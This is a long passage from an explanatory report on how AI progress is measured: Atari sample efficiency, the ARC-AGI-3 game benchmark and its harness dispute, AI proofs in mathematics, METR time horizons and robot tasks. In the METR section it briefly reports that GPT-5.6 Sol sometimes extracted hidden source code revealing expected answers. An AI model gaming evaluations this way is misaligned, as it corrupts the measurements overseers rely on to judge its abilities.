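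MuZero does badly under this limit, with a median of 23% of the tester's score. In *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data*, Ye, Liu and colleagues (2021) made three changes to MuZero to create EfficientZero, which reached a median of 109% and a mean of 194%.

EfficientZero's most important change gives the agent more to learn from at each step. MuZero's model learns from rewards, estimated values and the moves its search rates highest, which provide little information when the agent has little experience. EfficientZero also compares the hidden state it predicted with the one it computes from the screen that followed. This adds information because a hidden state contains at least several hundred numbers, while a reward is only one. Without this change, the mean score fell to 88%.

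EfficientZero also predicts the total reward over several steps instead of the reward at each one. In Pong, it is easier to predict that a motionless player will miss the ball than to predict the frame in which the point will be lost. The third change deals with old recordings, which show how a less skilled version of the agent played. EfficientZero uses fewer of the rewards in these recordings and estimates the rest with a new search. Removing either of these two changes lowered the mean to just under 150%.

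The mean makes EfficientZero look better than it was. Its score in Breakout was about 1,430% of the tester's, and without that game the mean would be about 145%. It beat the tester in 14 of the 26 games, but in Frostbite it scored 296 points to the tester's 4,335.

In *Bigger, Better, Faster*, Schwarzer, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2023) got a similar result without planning. Their agent, BBF, averaged above 100% across the middle half of its results, a measure that limits the effect of games like Breakout. BBF uses a much larger network than DQN, but size alone does not help. When the researchers enlarged an earlier agent's network, its performance collapsed. A large network easily learns chance patterns in a small amount of experience. BBF counters this by shrinking its connection strengths and periodically resetting part of the network towards random values.

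These precautions let BBF train much more on the same experience. It makes eight corrections to its network for every action, or 800,000 in two hours of play, compared with the 25,000 DQN would make. Like EfficientZero, BBF learns to predict its own future hidden states, and it performed much worse without this training.

On 55 games with sticky actions, BBF played about as well after two hours of play as DQN did after 256 hours. The 29 games outside the standard 26-game test were harder, but BBF's improvements generally helped even more there, so they were not tuned only to the standard games. Still, no agent had matched the human tester in all 26 games after only two hours of play.

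Progress since then has been slower. *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* (2025) names EfficientZero V2, a successor from 2024, as the best agent on the test. The paper's own agent had a mean of 134%, below that of the original EfficientZero. In *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale*, Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox (2026) trained five BBF networks together and averaged their estimates. With two corrections per action, this raised the average of the middle half from 84% to 96% but took about eight times as much computing. Scores in some games have hardly improved. In Alien, where the tester scored 7,128, EfficientZero scored 809 and the agent in *NASDAQ* (2026) scored 1,183.

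*Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) still uses the human tester's scores that DeepMind published with DQN in 2015. The novices in the 2017 experiment reached the tester's level within 15 minutes in three of four games, so an agent that takes two hours may still be learning several times more slowly than an ordinary person.

Even so, cutting the necessary play from hundreds of hours to two is a large improvement. It shows that much of DQN's slowness came from how it used its experience, and that learning from pixels does not inherently require so much play.

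### Games that do not wait

Hours of play are also an incomplete measure because a simulated game stops while the agent computes. BBF's two hours of play took about ten hours to run on half of a powerful graphics processor. John Carmack, the programmer of DOOM and founder of the AI company Keen Technologies, has criticised such "turn-based" simulations, according to Amii's *Keen Technologies Research Directions* (2025).

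Carmack's company built a robot that operates an ordinary Atari joystick while a camera films the screen. Javed, Modayil and colleagues report in *Physical Atari* (2026) that the system takes about 165 milliseconds to respond, excluding the time its network needs to choose an action. This is similar to a person's reaction time. Their agent trained on six games, including Pong and Ms. Pac-Man, for five and a half hours each and improved at all of them. They give average rewards rather than human-normalised scores, so its learning speed can't yet be compared with a person's.

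The researchers also moved trained agents to a second robot of the same design. Performance fell in all six games. In Pong, the agent moved the paddle the right way but kept narrowly missing the ball. Performance improved again in the two games where the researchers let the agent keep learning. People have to make the same kind of adjustment when they pick up a different controller.

Large networks are also at a disadvantage in real time because they take longer to choose an action. In *Enabling Realtime Reinforcement Learning at Scale with Staggered Asynchronous Inference*, Riemer, Subbaraj and colleagues (2025) run several copies of the decision process with staggered starts, so that one finishes at every step of the game. Mila's article about this work, *Real-time Reinforcement Learning*, describes tests on Game Boy and Atari games running at the speed people play them. With enough computing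 power, a network of any size can act at every step, although each action is still based on a slightly old picture of the game.

### Counting what a learner already knew

Pretrained models make all these comparisons harder. The agent in *IPR-1* (2026) trained on more than 1,000 games and can play some new ones without any practice on them. That is better than any person if we measure only practice on the new game, but the agent needed a great deal of experience if we include the games it trained on.

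For language models, the prior experience is larger still. Meta trained its Llama 3 models (2024) on more than 15 trillion tokens, or roughly 11 trillion words. A person who read for two hours a day at 250 words a minute would read about 770 million words in 70 years, so the training text equals about 14,000 lifetimes of reading. Text from the web includes manuals and walkthroughs for well-known games. In the Frostbite experiment, reading the manual once raised people's first scores about fivefold, so a model trained on that manual does not start the game as a beginner.

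Counting all experience does not settle whether people or machines learn faster, because people also have experience from before they play. A 20-year-old has been awake for about 117,000 hours, while DQN's practice on all 49 of its games adds up to about 45,000. By this measure, DQN had less experience than the person, although it learned the games more slowly. This count also leaves out whatever evolution contributed to the human brain.

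Hours spent on the new game show how soon a learner becomes useful, while total experience is a better guide to how efficient its learning method is. Chollet's definition of intelligence takes both prior knowledge and experience into account, but nobody has a common unit for comparing a childhood with a trillion words of text. In his slides for Keen Technologies, *Research Directions*, Carmack writes that "LLMs can know everything without learning anything". This goes too far, since a language model can use what it has seen earlier in a session. But when such a model plays a famous game well, researchers can't tell from its score how much it learned from playing and how much it had already read. They can reduce this uncertainty by inventing a game, so that neither the model nor a human player can have studied it beforehand.

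## Tests on games the agent has never seen

A program can score well on a familiar game without being able to learn anything. The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that tests AI systems on unfamiliar puzzles, demonstrated this in 2026 when it released a program that scores 100% on 25 public games by replaying the moves of people who had already solved them. On a held-out game, which neither the program nor its designers have seen, the program has no moves to replay and the designers cannot adjust its settings in advance. A program that cannot learn or reason will almost certainly fail such a game, so a high score on one is much stronger evidence of those abilities than the same score on a familiar game.

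The strength of a test depends on what is new to the player. A new level of a familiar game is the weakest test of the three, a new game with written rules is stronger, and a new game whose rules the player has to discover is the strongest.

### New games with the rules supplied

Michael Genesereth's group at Stanford University started a yearly General Game Playing competition in 2005. Shortly before a match, each program received the rules of a new game in formal logic. The rules specified the starting position, the legal moves in any position, what each move changed, when the game ended, and how many points each player earned. The organisers scrambled the names in the rules, so a program could not recognise chess from the word "bishop". Each program had several minutes to study the rules and usually less than a minute for each move.

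CadiaPlayer, from Reykjavik University, won the competition in 2007 and 2008. It planned by sampling simulated games, much as MC-AIXI-CTW does, but it had a perfect model of every game from the start. The competition therefore gives good evidence that one program can plan in many unfamiliar games, but almost no evidence about whether a program can learn how a game works, which is what Hutter's program was meant to do.

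### New levels of the same game

In 2018, Karl Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI measured how well a learning agent handles new levels of the game it trained on, a much smaller change than a new game. They wrote CoinRun, a platform game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin at the far end. A program generates each level, so the researchers could train an agent on a fixed set of levels and test it on others.

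Researchers trained agents on sets of between 100 and 16,000 levels of a platform game. Agents trained on fewer than 4,000 levels did far better on those levels than on new ones, so they had partly memorised them. A gap remained even with 16,000. The following year, the same group released Procgen, a collection of 16 games with procedurally generated levels. In some of them, agents needed as many as 10,000 training levels before they played new levels about as well as familiar ones. People usually need far fewer levels of practice before they can manage a new one.

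An agent can also succeed on new levels without having learned the intended goal. Lauro Langosco and colleagues later trained agents on CoinRun with the coin in its usual place at the end of the level, then moved it. The agents often ran straight past the coin to the end. They had learned to run to the right, a mistake that no test with the coin at the end could have revealed.

These results make the arcade scores look less general, since the Atari agents took their tests on the very games they had practised.

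### New tasks in virtual worlds

DeepMind tried to directly train an agent's ability to adapt. The agent, AdA (2023), acts in a three-dimensional world with more than 10⁴⁰ possible tasks. Each task has a goal and some rules about objects. For example, a purple cube that touches a yellow ball might turn both into a black pyramid. The agent can see the goal, but some rules may be hidden, so it has to experiment.

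AdA gets several attempts at each task and remembers the earlier ones. During training, a program chose tasks that were neither too easy nor too hard, and rewarded AdA for doing well over all its attempts. During testing, the connections in AdA's network were fixed, so it could learn only through its memory. On held-out tasks, it tried combinations, remembered what happened and did better on later attempts. On a set of tasks that people had designed by hand, it improved about as quickly as human players did. This was a large advance on the agents that needed thousands of levels. However, AdA had practised on a vast number of training tasks, and every held-out task used the same kinds of object, goal and rule.

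Google DeepMind's SIMA 2 (November 2025) plays commercial video games from the screen with a virtual keyboard and mouse. It uses Google's language model Gemini and follows instructions such as "build a shelter". The researchers tested it on two games it had not been trained on: ASKA, about a Viking settlement, and a research version of Minecraft. SIMA 2 completed clearly more tasks in both than its predecessor, but it still struggled with tasks of many steps and had only a short memory of what it had done. Although SIMA 2 had not played Minecraft before, Gemini's training text almost certainly contained a great deal about it. A person also told SIMA 2 what to do, so it did not have to work out the goal itself.

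### ARC-AGI-3: no rules and no goal

The most demanding test of this kind so far is *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), from the foundation that Chollet and Mike Knoop set up. It has 135 games that come without stated rules or goals. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours, and has at most five keys, an undo button and the ability to select a cell. Nothing moves between turns, so reaction speed doesn't matter. A language model receives the grid as text and is told that it is playing a game and should win.

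An in-house studio designed the games. They rely only on ideas that almost everyone has, for example that objects persist, bounce and fall, or that some things pursue goals. The designers left out letters, numbers and recognisable pictures, because a key or a flower would give a hint to anyone who knows what it is for. To check that a game was new, they tested whether one program could solve both it and an existing game while being at least 50% shorter than two separate programs. If so, the games were probably too alike. This practical test is related to Kolmogorov complexity.

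The first level of each game is an easy introduction, and later levels combine what the player has learned. On levels after the first, random play must succeed no more than once in 10,000 attempts.

Of the 135 games, 25 are public. The foundation uses 55 *semi-private* games to test commercial models and 55 *fully private* games for its competition. The semi-private games carry a small risk of leaking, because testing a company's model sends the screens to the company's computers. The private games are harder than the public ones and deliberately different from them, which limits how much practice on the public set helps.

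Ten members of the public tried each game at a test centre in San Francisco. The foundation kept a game only if at least two people finished every level on their first attempt, and many games had six or more finishers. The median attempt took 7.4 minutes. When the foundation says people can solve 100% of the games, it means some people solved each game, not that a typical person solves them all.

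### How the scoring works

The score measures how few actions an agent needs compared with people who are also seeing the game for the first time. For one level,

level score = (smaller of 1.15 and human actions ÷ agent's actions)²

The human figure comes from the person ranked in the middle of those who finished the level, for example the third of five. If that person took 10 actions and the agent takes 20, the agent scores 25% for the level. If it takes 100, it scores 1%. An unfinished level scores zero. Only actions that affect the game count, so thinking and calculation don't lower the score.

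Later levels weigh more. In a game of five levels, the first counts for 1/15 of the total and the fifth for 5/15. An agent that finishes the first four levels with twice the human number of actions therefore scores

(1 + 2 + 3 + 4) ÷ 15 × 25% ≈ 16.7%

and even with perfect efficiency on those four levels, a cap would limit it to 66.7%. The overall score is the average over all games. To save money, the foundation stops an agent that has used five times the human number of actions on a level, which costs it at most 4% of that level's score.

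A score of 10% on this scale can mean that an agent finished few levels or that it finished most of them slowly. The average person would score below 100%, because the human figure for each level leaves out everyone who got stuck. OpenAI used the foundation's records to estimate that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games (*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, 2026).

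On the forum LessWrong, momom2 objects that the human figures are noisy and that squaring punishes slow play for no good reason. The complaint about noise is fair, since only ten people tried each game. But counting actions has a good purpose, which is to stop brute force. A program called StochasticGoose won a preview competition in 2025 by searching through actions that changed the screen. According to the podcast host Tim Scarfe, the method's performance collapsed once the organisers scored efficiency.

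### From half a percent to 100%

When the test opened in March 2026, the best model scored 0.51%. The table shows the scores that ARC Prize verified on held-out games over the rest of the year. The *standard harness* lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes in its replies. The *provider adapter* also preserves the model's private reasoning from one action to the next and condenses long histories.

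| Reported in 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.51% | – |
| May | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78% | – |
| Late July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |

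The early failures came from misunderstanding the games. For *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize staff reviewed 160 recorded attempts along with the models' reasoning. Typically, a model correctly noticed what one action did but drew the wrong conclusion from it about how the whole game worked.

Claude Opus 5 roughly quadrupled the record in July. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that the model finished five public games that no model had beaten before. The Decoder reports that it translated puzzles into algebra and worked out equations for reflections, which the testers had not seen a model do before.

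ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published on 3 September, describes the largest jump. Astra used fewer actions than the median tested person on 96% of levels. It turned each unfamiliar game into a compact set of logical rules and invented a shorthand to track it. In one game, its notes listed the current level, the direction a central hub pointed, the lengths of several moving parts, and which control changed each of them.

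In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) writes that he feels vindicated, having argued for such symbolic models for nearly a decade, often against hostility. But he doesn't accept the result as proof of AGI, because nobody knows how robust the ability is. He expects Astra to have many problems with open-ended tasks in the real world, where there may be no clear way to check an answer.

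In November, TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reported that Astra's successor was the first model to reach 100%, and that users were complaining of faults. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, gives the results that the foundation released on 4 December, including those of its open competition. Tufa Labs, a research group in Zurich, won the ARC-AGI-3 part with 72.56%, though a grand prize of $700,000 remains unclaimed. The winning programs are open source and can run offline, so the private games never had to reach a company's servers. Tufa Labs' score is therefore better evidence of performance on new games, although it is lower than Astra's. However, Tufa Labs built its system for this test, while OpenAI sells Astra for general use.

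### What counts as the agent

In September, the same model scored 62.7% with one set of software around it and 99.9% with another. The dispute over which score to believe had begun in July, when OpenAI investigated why GPT-5.6 Sol, which had solved open problems in mathematics, could hardly play these games.

OpenAI found two causes in the official harness. After every action, the harness discarded the model's private reasoning, so the model had to work out the game again from a list of past moves and its own brief notes. The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters. A single screen has 4,096 cells, so the conversation could hold at most 42 screens. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old messages instead of deleting them, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. Sol also wrote a sixth as much text, because it still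 had its earlier reasoning and needed less before each action.

The foundation used a bare harness because it wanted to measure the intelligence of the model, not that of the people who prepare it for a particular test. It had also seen that such preparation can produce misleading scores. Researchers at Duke University built a harness around Claude Opus 4.6 while looking at three of the public games. The harness raised the model's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one public game, but on another game the score was 0% with or without it.

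Both sides have a point, but about different kinds of help. A harness with strategies for grid puzzles contains part of the solution, while memory contains none of it and is as useful for writing software as for playing games. A person who forgot every thought after every move would also do badly at a new game, and few people would call the result a measure of that person's intelligence. The theory of AIXI supports OpenAI's position here. An agent in that theory chooses each action based on its complete history, so a model that loses its history is in effect a different and weaker agent.

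The title of Constantin (2026), *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, goes too far, because the 99.9% score required both. With much the same kind of memory, GPT-5.6 Sol reached only 38.3%, and on easier games. The record with the standard harness also rose from 7.78% to 62.7% between July and September, which a better memory cannot explain.

The choice of harness affects comparisons between companies. Claude Fable 5.2 beats GPT-6.2 Astra under the standard harness, possibly because it keeps better notes for itself, but GPT-6.2 Astra has the perfect score. The adapter also preserves reasoning in a form that outsiders can't read. ARC Prize now publishes both scores. The adapter score is probably the better guide to what a customer can do with the product, while the standard score is the one to use for comparing models under identical conditions.

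### Writing the rules as a program

A more ambitious harness appeared in July. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, call it Schema and compare its method to that of a physicist. The harness has a language model do the following:

1. Decide what the coloured cells represent, such as objects, their positions and the relations between them.
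2. Write a program that calculates how each action changes these objects.
3. Run the program on everything that has happened so far. If it gets any event wrong, revise it.
4. Use the program to try out plans, carry out a promising one, and return to the earlier steps if the game does something unexpected.

Suppose a player presses "up" three times and a blue block rises by one cell each time. A program with the rule "up raises the block by one cell" fits all three events. On the fourth press, the block is below a grey cell and doesn't move. The program fails this test, so the model might add "unless the cell above is grey" to the rule. The new program has to reproduce all four events before the model plans with it.

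Schema scored 98.98% on the public games with two Claude models and 95.35% with GPT-5.6 Sol, which had scored 13.33% under the official harness. Zeng and colleagues measured these scores themselves and had no score on held-out games. They reran every game that scored below 80, using a stronger model or setting, and kept the better result.

Like AIXI, Schema treats a possible environment as a program, rejects programs that contradict the history, and plans by simulating the future with those that remain. Schema can also express rules that MC-AIXI-CTW's trees could not, such as the one about the key and the door.

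Schema differs from AIXI in where its programs come from. AIXI starts with every program, whereas Schema has only those that its language model proposes. If the model never proposes the right rule, no amount of testing will produce it. The model's training on human text and code takes the place of the universal prior, leading it to propose some rules before others. Nobody has written down the prior that results from this training or proved anything about it.

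Schema also plans with its current best program, while AIXI averages over all the programs that still fit its observations. That average led AIXI to try the unfamiliar lever in the earlier example, whereas Schema relies on the language model to suggest such experiments. AIXI also receives a reward in every cycle, but an ARC-AGI-3 player has to guess the goal, with little evidence until a level ends.

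These differences make Schema practical to run. A search through programs in order of length would never reach one of realistic size, but a language model can often propose a nearly correct one immediately. EMPA had a similar advantage, but its designers had to write the language it used for game rules.

Other researchers got similar results on the public games in other ways. *VISTA* (Kaiming He, 2026) gave Claude Opus 5 a searchable, exact visual record of past screens. The model's score rose from 40.68% to 100%, and it used 57.4% fewer actions than first-time human players. Strands Agents, a toolkit for building agents, reached 99.95% with the same model and a general-purpose harness, and the model wrote 734 small programs for the 25 games in the process.

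In *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification*, Rodionov (2026) asks which parts of such a harness matter and warns that a result of this kind shows "saturation of the public set only". The model in that experiment was newer than the public games, so it might have been trained on them. The same warning applies to every score on the public games reported here, including Schema's.

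The September result suggests that the model itself could do much of what Schema contributed. Astra described its games in logical rules although nobody had given it Schema's procedure. The foundation had predicted in the spring that good general ideas would move from outside harnesses into the models, as step-by-step reasoning had. ARC Prize also reports that Tufa Labs found in an earlier round of the competition that hand-made tools made its model perform worse.

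### Why Pokémon is weaker evidence

Language models finished Pokémon games before they could play most of these small puzzles. OpenAI notes that GPT-5.6 Sol had beaten *Pokémon FireRed* using only screen images when its ARC-AGI-3 score was 7.8%. Pokémon is a good test of persistence and memory because it is far longer than any ARC-AGI-3 game and a player has to pursue goals over many thousands of actions.

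Pokémon is a poor test of what an agent can discover for itself, because fans have been publishing maps, walkthroughs and tables of Pokémon's strengths since the 1990s. In 2025, while playing *Pokémon Blue*, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro repeatedly searched for an item called Tea that would get it past some guards. Tea exists only in the later remakes, so Gemini could not have learned about it from the game it was playing.

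Gemini's harness also mattered, because its tools read information from the game's memory and helped find routes. Karten's *Continual Harness* describes an agent that started *Pokémon Red* and *Pokémon Emerald* without hand-made tools and wrote its own reusable skills as it played. It completed the early stages and some of the middle ones. That progress can't be credited to tools the designers built in, but the model may still have learned about the games from its training data.

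A newer game reduces that doubt. OpenAI also cites a run in which GPT-5.6 Sol beat a randomised daily challenge in *Slay the Spire 2*, a card game released after the model's training cutoff. The model could not have read a guide to it, but the game is a sequel, and there is plenty of writing about the original.

### The September result and the five questions

Astra was the same agent throughout in a stronger sense than the Atari agents were, because one trained network played all 55 games with the same harness and without retraining. ARC Prize ran it at several levels of reasoning effort and reported the best result. This could have inflated the score, but with the adapter, the four highest levels all scored between 98.4% and 99.9%.

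It is harder to say what the designers built in. The adapter contains no hints about the games, but OpenAI trained the model on an enormous quantity of human writing and has not published what else went into it. The games' format had been public for more than five months, and OpenAI had studied it closely in July. The company could have trained Astra on thousands of artificial games of the same type, though it may not have. The foundation believes something similar happened with its two earlier tests. When it ran Google's Gemini 3 on puzzles from one of them, the model's reasoning used the test's numbering of colours, which nobody had given it.

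Astra was familiar with this kind of game, though as far as anyone knows the individual games were new to it. Under Chollet's idea of developer-aware generalisation, a task should also be new to the system's designers. OpenAI's engineers had not seen the 55 games, but they knew the test would consist of turn-based puzzles on a coloured grid. Astra was therefore less prepared than AdA, which had practised on a very large number of tasks of the same family, but better prepared than a person who walks into the test centre knowing nothing about the test.

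Astra needed little experience with the new games, usually less than a person who was also playing for the first time. The comparison would change if it included the text Astra was trained on, as it would for any language model, or the computation Astra used. The best run cost $18,817, or about $342 a game. Human testers received $115 to $140 for a session of about nine games, plus $5 for each game they solved, which comes to about $13 to $21 a game. Like AIXI's definition, the ARC-AGI-3 score leaves out computation, and Wang's objection about limited resources applies to both. If prices keep falling, the cost will not remain an obstacle. With the standard harness, Astra's runs even became cheaper when it reasoned more, because it needed fewer actions.

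Success did continue on harder tasks within the test. The later levels combine several ideas and count for most of the score, and the held-out games are harder than the public ones. ARC-AGI-3 is also harder for machines than its two predecessors. Models were already scoring above 90% on those when they still failed on ARC-AGI-3. But the games are small. Most take a person a few minutes, nothing happens while the player thinks, and every game has a solution that its designer put there. The foundation is working on ARC-AGI-4 for the first quarter of 2027. According to Faisal, its tasks will require an agent to come up with new ideas, while the present ones can be solved by applying known ideas to a new situation.

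## Results from systems used outside games

Hutter's list of next steps ended with "some selected real-world problems". By the end of 2026, general-purpose AI models had solved mathematical problems that people had worked on for decades, but could not reliably put a dish into a dishwasher.

### An open problem in mathematics

On 23 November 2026, the AI company Anthropic released a proof that VP ≠ VNP, which Leslie Valiant had conjectured in 1979. OpenAI released another proof about four hours later. The conjecture concerns calculations that use only addition and multiplication. Roughly, VP contains the formulas that a small number of these operations can compute, while VNP also contains formulas that add up an enormous number of cases. Valiant conjectured that a small number of operations cannot compute some of the formulas in VNP.

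The standard example is the *permanent* of a square table of numbers. To calculate it, pick one number from each row without using any column twice, multiply the numbers, and add up the results for every possible way of picking. The *determinant* uses the same products but subtracts half of them. Gil (2026), in *What VP ≠ VNP Means (In 3 Minutes)*, works out both for a table with the rows 1 2 3, 4 5 6 and 7 8 9, in which the first product is 1 × 5 × 9 = 45:

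determinant = 45 + 84 + 96 − 105 − 72 − 48 = 0

permanent = 45 + 84 + 96 + 105 + 72 + 48 = 450

The permanent and determinant of a table with 3 rows and 3 columns each combine 6 products, but with 20 rows and columns they each combine about 2.4 billion billion. A standard method computes the larger determinant in only several thousand steps, without listing the products. Both companies' proofs, which a computer can check, show that addition and multiplication alone offer no comparable shortcut for the permanent. Over ordinary numbers, the count of these operations it requires grows faster than any fixed power of the table's size. Anthropic's proof runs to 70 pages, according to *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture* (Faisal, 2026). Its model Claude also wrote the proof out in about 73,000 lines of Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs.

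The result does not settle whether P equals NP, the more famous question of whether every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. Naru News' *What is the VP ≠ VNP conjecture?* explains that an ordinary computer can manipulate the individual bits of a number, which leaves room for shortcuts that addition and multiplication don't allow. In *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明*, 张 (2026) reports that Tom Gur of Cambridge thinks the work goes far beyond earlier techniques, and that Varun Kanade of Oxford expects P versus NP to need new methods.

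An open problem is an unusually good test of whether a model can produce something new. Nobody knew a proof, so there was none for the models to memorise or the engineers to build in. The two companies' proofs also differ in some key steps.

This kind of mathematics resembles a game in one respect, though, because Lean either accepts a proof or rejects it. A system can therefore make a vast number of attempts and know when one has succeeded. The attempts can be expensive. In September, an OpenAI model proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can develop a singularity in finite time, meaning that the solution breaks down. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that the effort took about a week, roughly 10,000 agents and millions of dollars. That expense might count against the system under Wang's definition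 of intelligence, which depends on what a system does with limited resources, though people had been unable to solve the problem with any amount of money. A better reason for caution is that companies choose which results to announce, so outsiders don't know how many similar attempts fail.

### Software tasks measured in human hours

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures progress on software by how long each task takes a person. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. Skilled professionals first do most of the tasks against the clock. An AI agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve that relates its success rate to the human time. In simplified form, the curve is

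chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^b)

where t is the time a person needs, b sets how steeply success falls, and h is the *50% time horizon*, the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time. If h is 2 hours and b is 1, the agent succeeds at 80% of half-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks.

METR's tasks are self-contained, mostly involve programming, and have results that a program can score, so a two-hour horizon does not mean that an agent can do any two hours of office work. The human times come from people new to the project, who are slower than those who know it well. A task's length is also only a rough guide to its difficulty. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, but among tasks that took people 90 minutes to three hours, it always solved about a third and never solved another third. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*,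 found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

By mid-2026, the best models had reached the limit of what the test could measure. METR considers horizon estimates above 16 hours unreliable, and Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* notes that only 5 of the 228 tasks take people that long. Cheating makes the estimates even less reliable. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model sometimes extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR estimated its horizon at about 11 hours counting cheating as failure, 71 hours leaving out those attempts, and over 270 hours counting them as successes, but does not endorse any of these numbers.

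Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 solved some tasks that no public model tested by METR had solved. However, METR (2026) judged that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, because it occasionally misread subtle instructions and chose poor measures of success.

Performance on everyday work is lower. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports OpenAI's data on agents used by its staff. The agents succeeded at 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours and at 79% of checks on training runs, but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for the software that runs OpenAI's models.

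In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) argues that OpenAI's and Google's estimates for real work discredit forecasts based on METR's chart. Extrapolating from benchmark scores gives the best models of 1 September a horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% success. OpenAI's estimate is about 12 minutes and Google's is about 9, so the extrapolated horizon is 133 and 177 times as long, respectively. These ratios fall to 33 and 41 when Naam compares the same models.

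Those horizons are short partly because they require 80% success. If an agent on METR's curve with b = 1 succeeded at 80% of 12-minute tasks, it would succeed at only 21% of three-hour tasks, far below the 46% OpenAI reports for tasks of about that length. Many failures on short tasks therefore probably have causes other than length. Some requests may be impossible or badly specified, an objection Naam also discusses. If one request in seven is impossible, an agent has to complete 93% of the others to reach 80% overall. Naam is right that the benchmark overstates what agents reliably do at work, but a 12-minute horizon does not mean that they rarely complete longer tasks.

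The research group Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own work. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the standard the group expects of its employees.

### More code than software

Even when agents write good code, their users may not produce much more finished software. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output with AI. The number of proposed code changes per developer doubled, and the firm did not later reverse a larger share of them than before, so the extra code is unlikely to have been mostly poor.

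A study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, which MIT Sloan described in September 2026, found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match.

Simple arithmetic shows how this can happen. Suppose a release takes 100 hours of work, 36 of them spent writing code, and AI makes the coding 2.8 times as fast. The total falls to 64 + 36 ÷ 2.8, or about 77 hours, so the same team can release about 30% more. The other 64 hours go into deciding what to build, reviewing changes, testing and talking to customers. These shares are invented, and the study does not prove that this is the cause. But an AGI in Hutter's sense would have to speed up those 64 hours of work too.

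### A language model in control of a robot

Written text prepares language models less directly for controlling robots. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes a simulated humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. A language model controls it by writing and running code. For each of ten tasks, the model gets five practice episodes and then faces ten new scenes with changes to the room, lighting, layout and task details.

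GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of the 100 scored episodes, compared with 43 for Claude Fable 5.2. It always succeeded at playing a given melody on a toy piano, adding a number on an abacus, and fitting a part onto a cart. Every model could also walk to a goal. These four tasks account for 40 of Astra's successes, and it succeeded in only 21 of the other 60 episodes. Across all the models, only 5 of 90 attempts ended with a dish in the dishwasher rack, and no model got any laundry into the washing machine.

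Tasks that sound intellectual, such as arithmetic on an abacus, were therefore easier than housework. As with games, the score depends on the software between the model and the task. In earlier tests from Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team*, models mostly failed when they had to control a robot's joints directly, but completed real tasks when they supervised a pretrained controller.

The models do worse at controlling physical robots, but they are improving quickly. 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026) reports tests by the robotics company XDOF, which had models operate real two-armed robots on 16 tasks, 30 times each. The average success rate was 19.6% for GPT-6 Astra and 41.2% for GPT-6.2 Astra two months later. The newer model tied a knot in a rope and spread out a T-shirt, which no model had managed in 143 earlier attempts.

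### Judging work that no program can score

Models have improved most where a program can check the result, and much less where a person has to judge it. In November 2026, METR added more open-ended tasks to its tests in an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). In one task, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers considered none of the designs useful. In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports some progress. METR now rates the best designs "borderline above the bar", whereas a year earlier they were clearly below it.

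*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can tell which research ideas are promising. Each model judged which proposal was better in 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals. The best model agreed with the experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people and 50% for guessing. *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* (Sarah Wang, 2026) reports a November rerun in which two newer models scored close to chance and one scored below it.

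With 92 pairs, luck typically moves a score by about 5 percentage points. A score of 60% is therefore only weak evidence of any ability, and a score slightly below 50% doesn't show that a model has bad taste. The gap between 60% and 77% is harder to explain by luck. The labels are experts' opinions, which can be wrong about which research will succeed. The rerun is still informative, because the newer models had improved greatly at mathematics and software but showed no visible improvement on this test.

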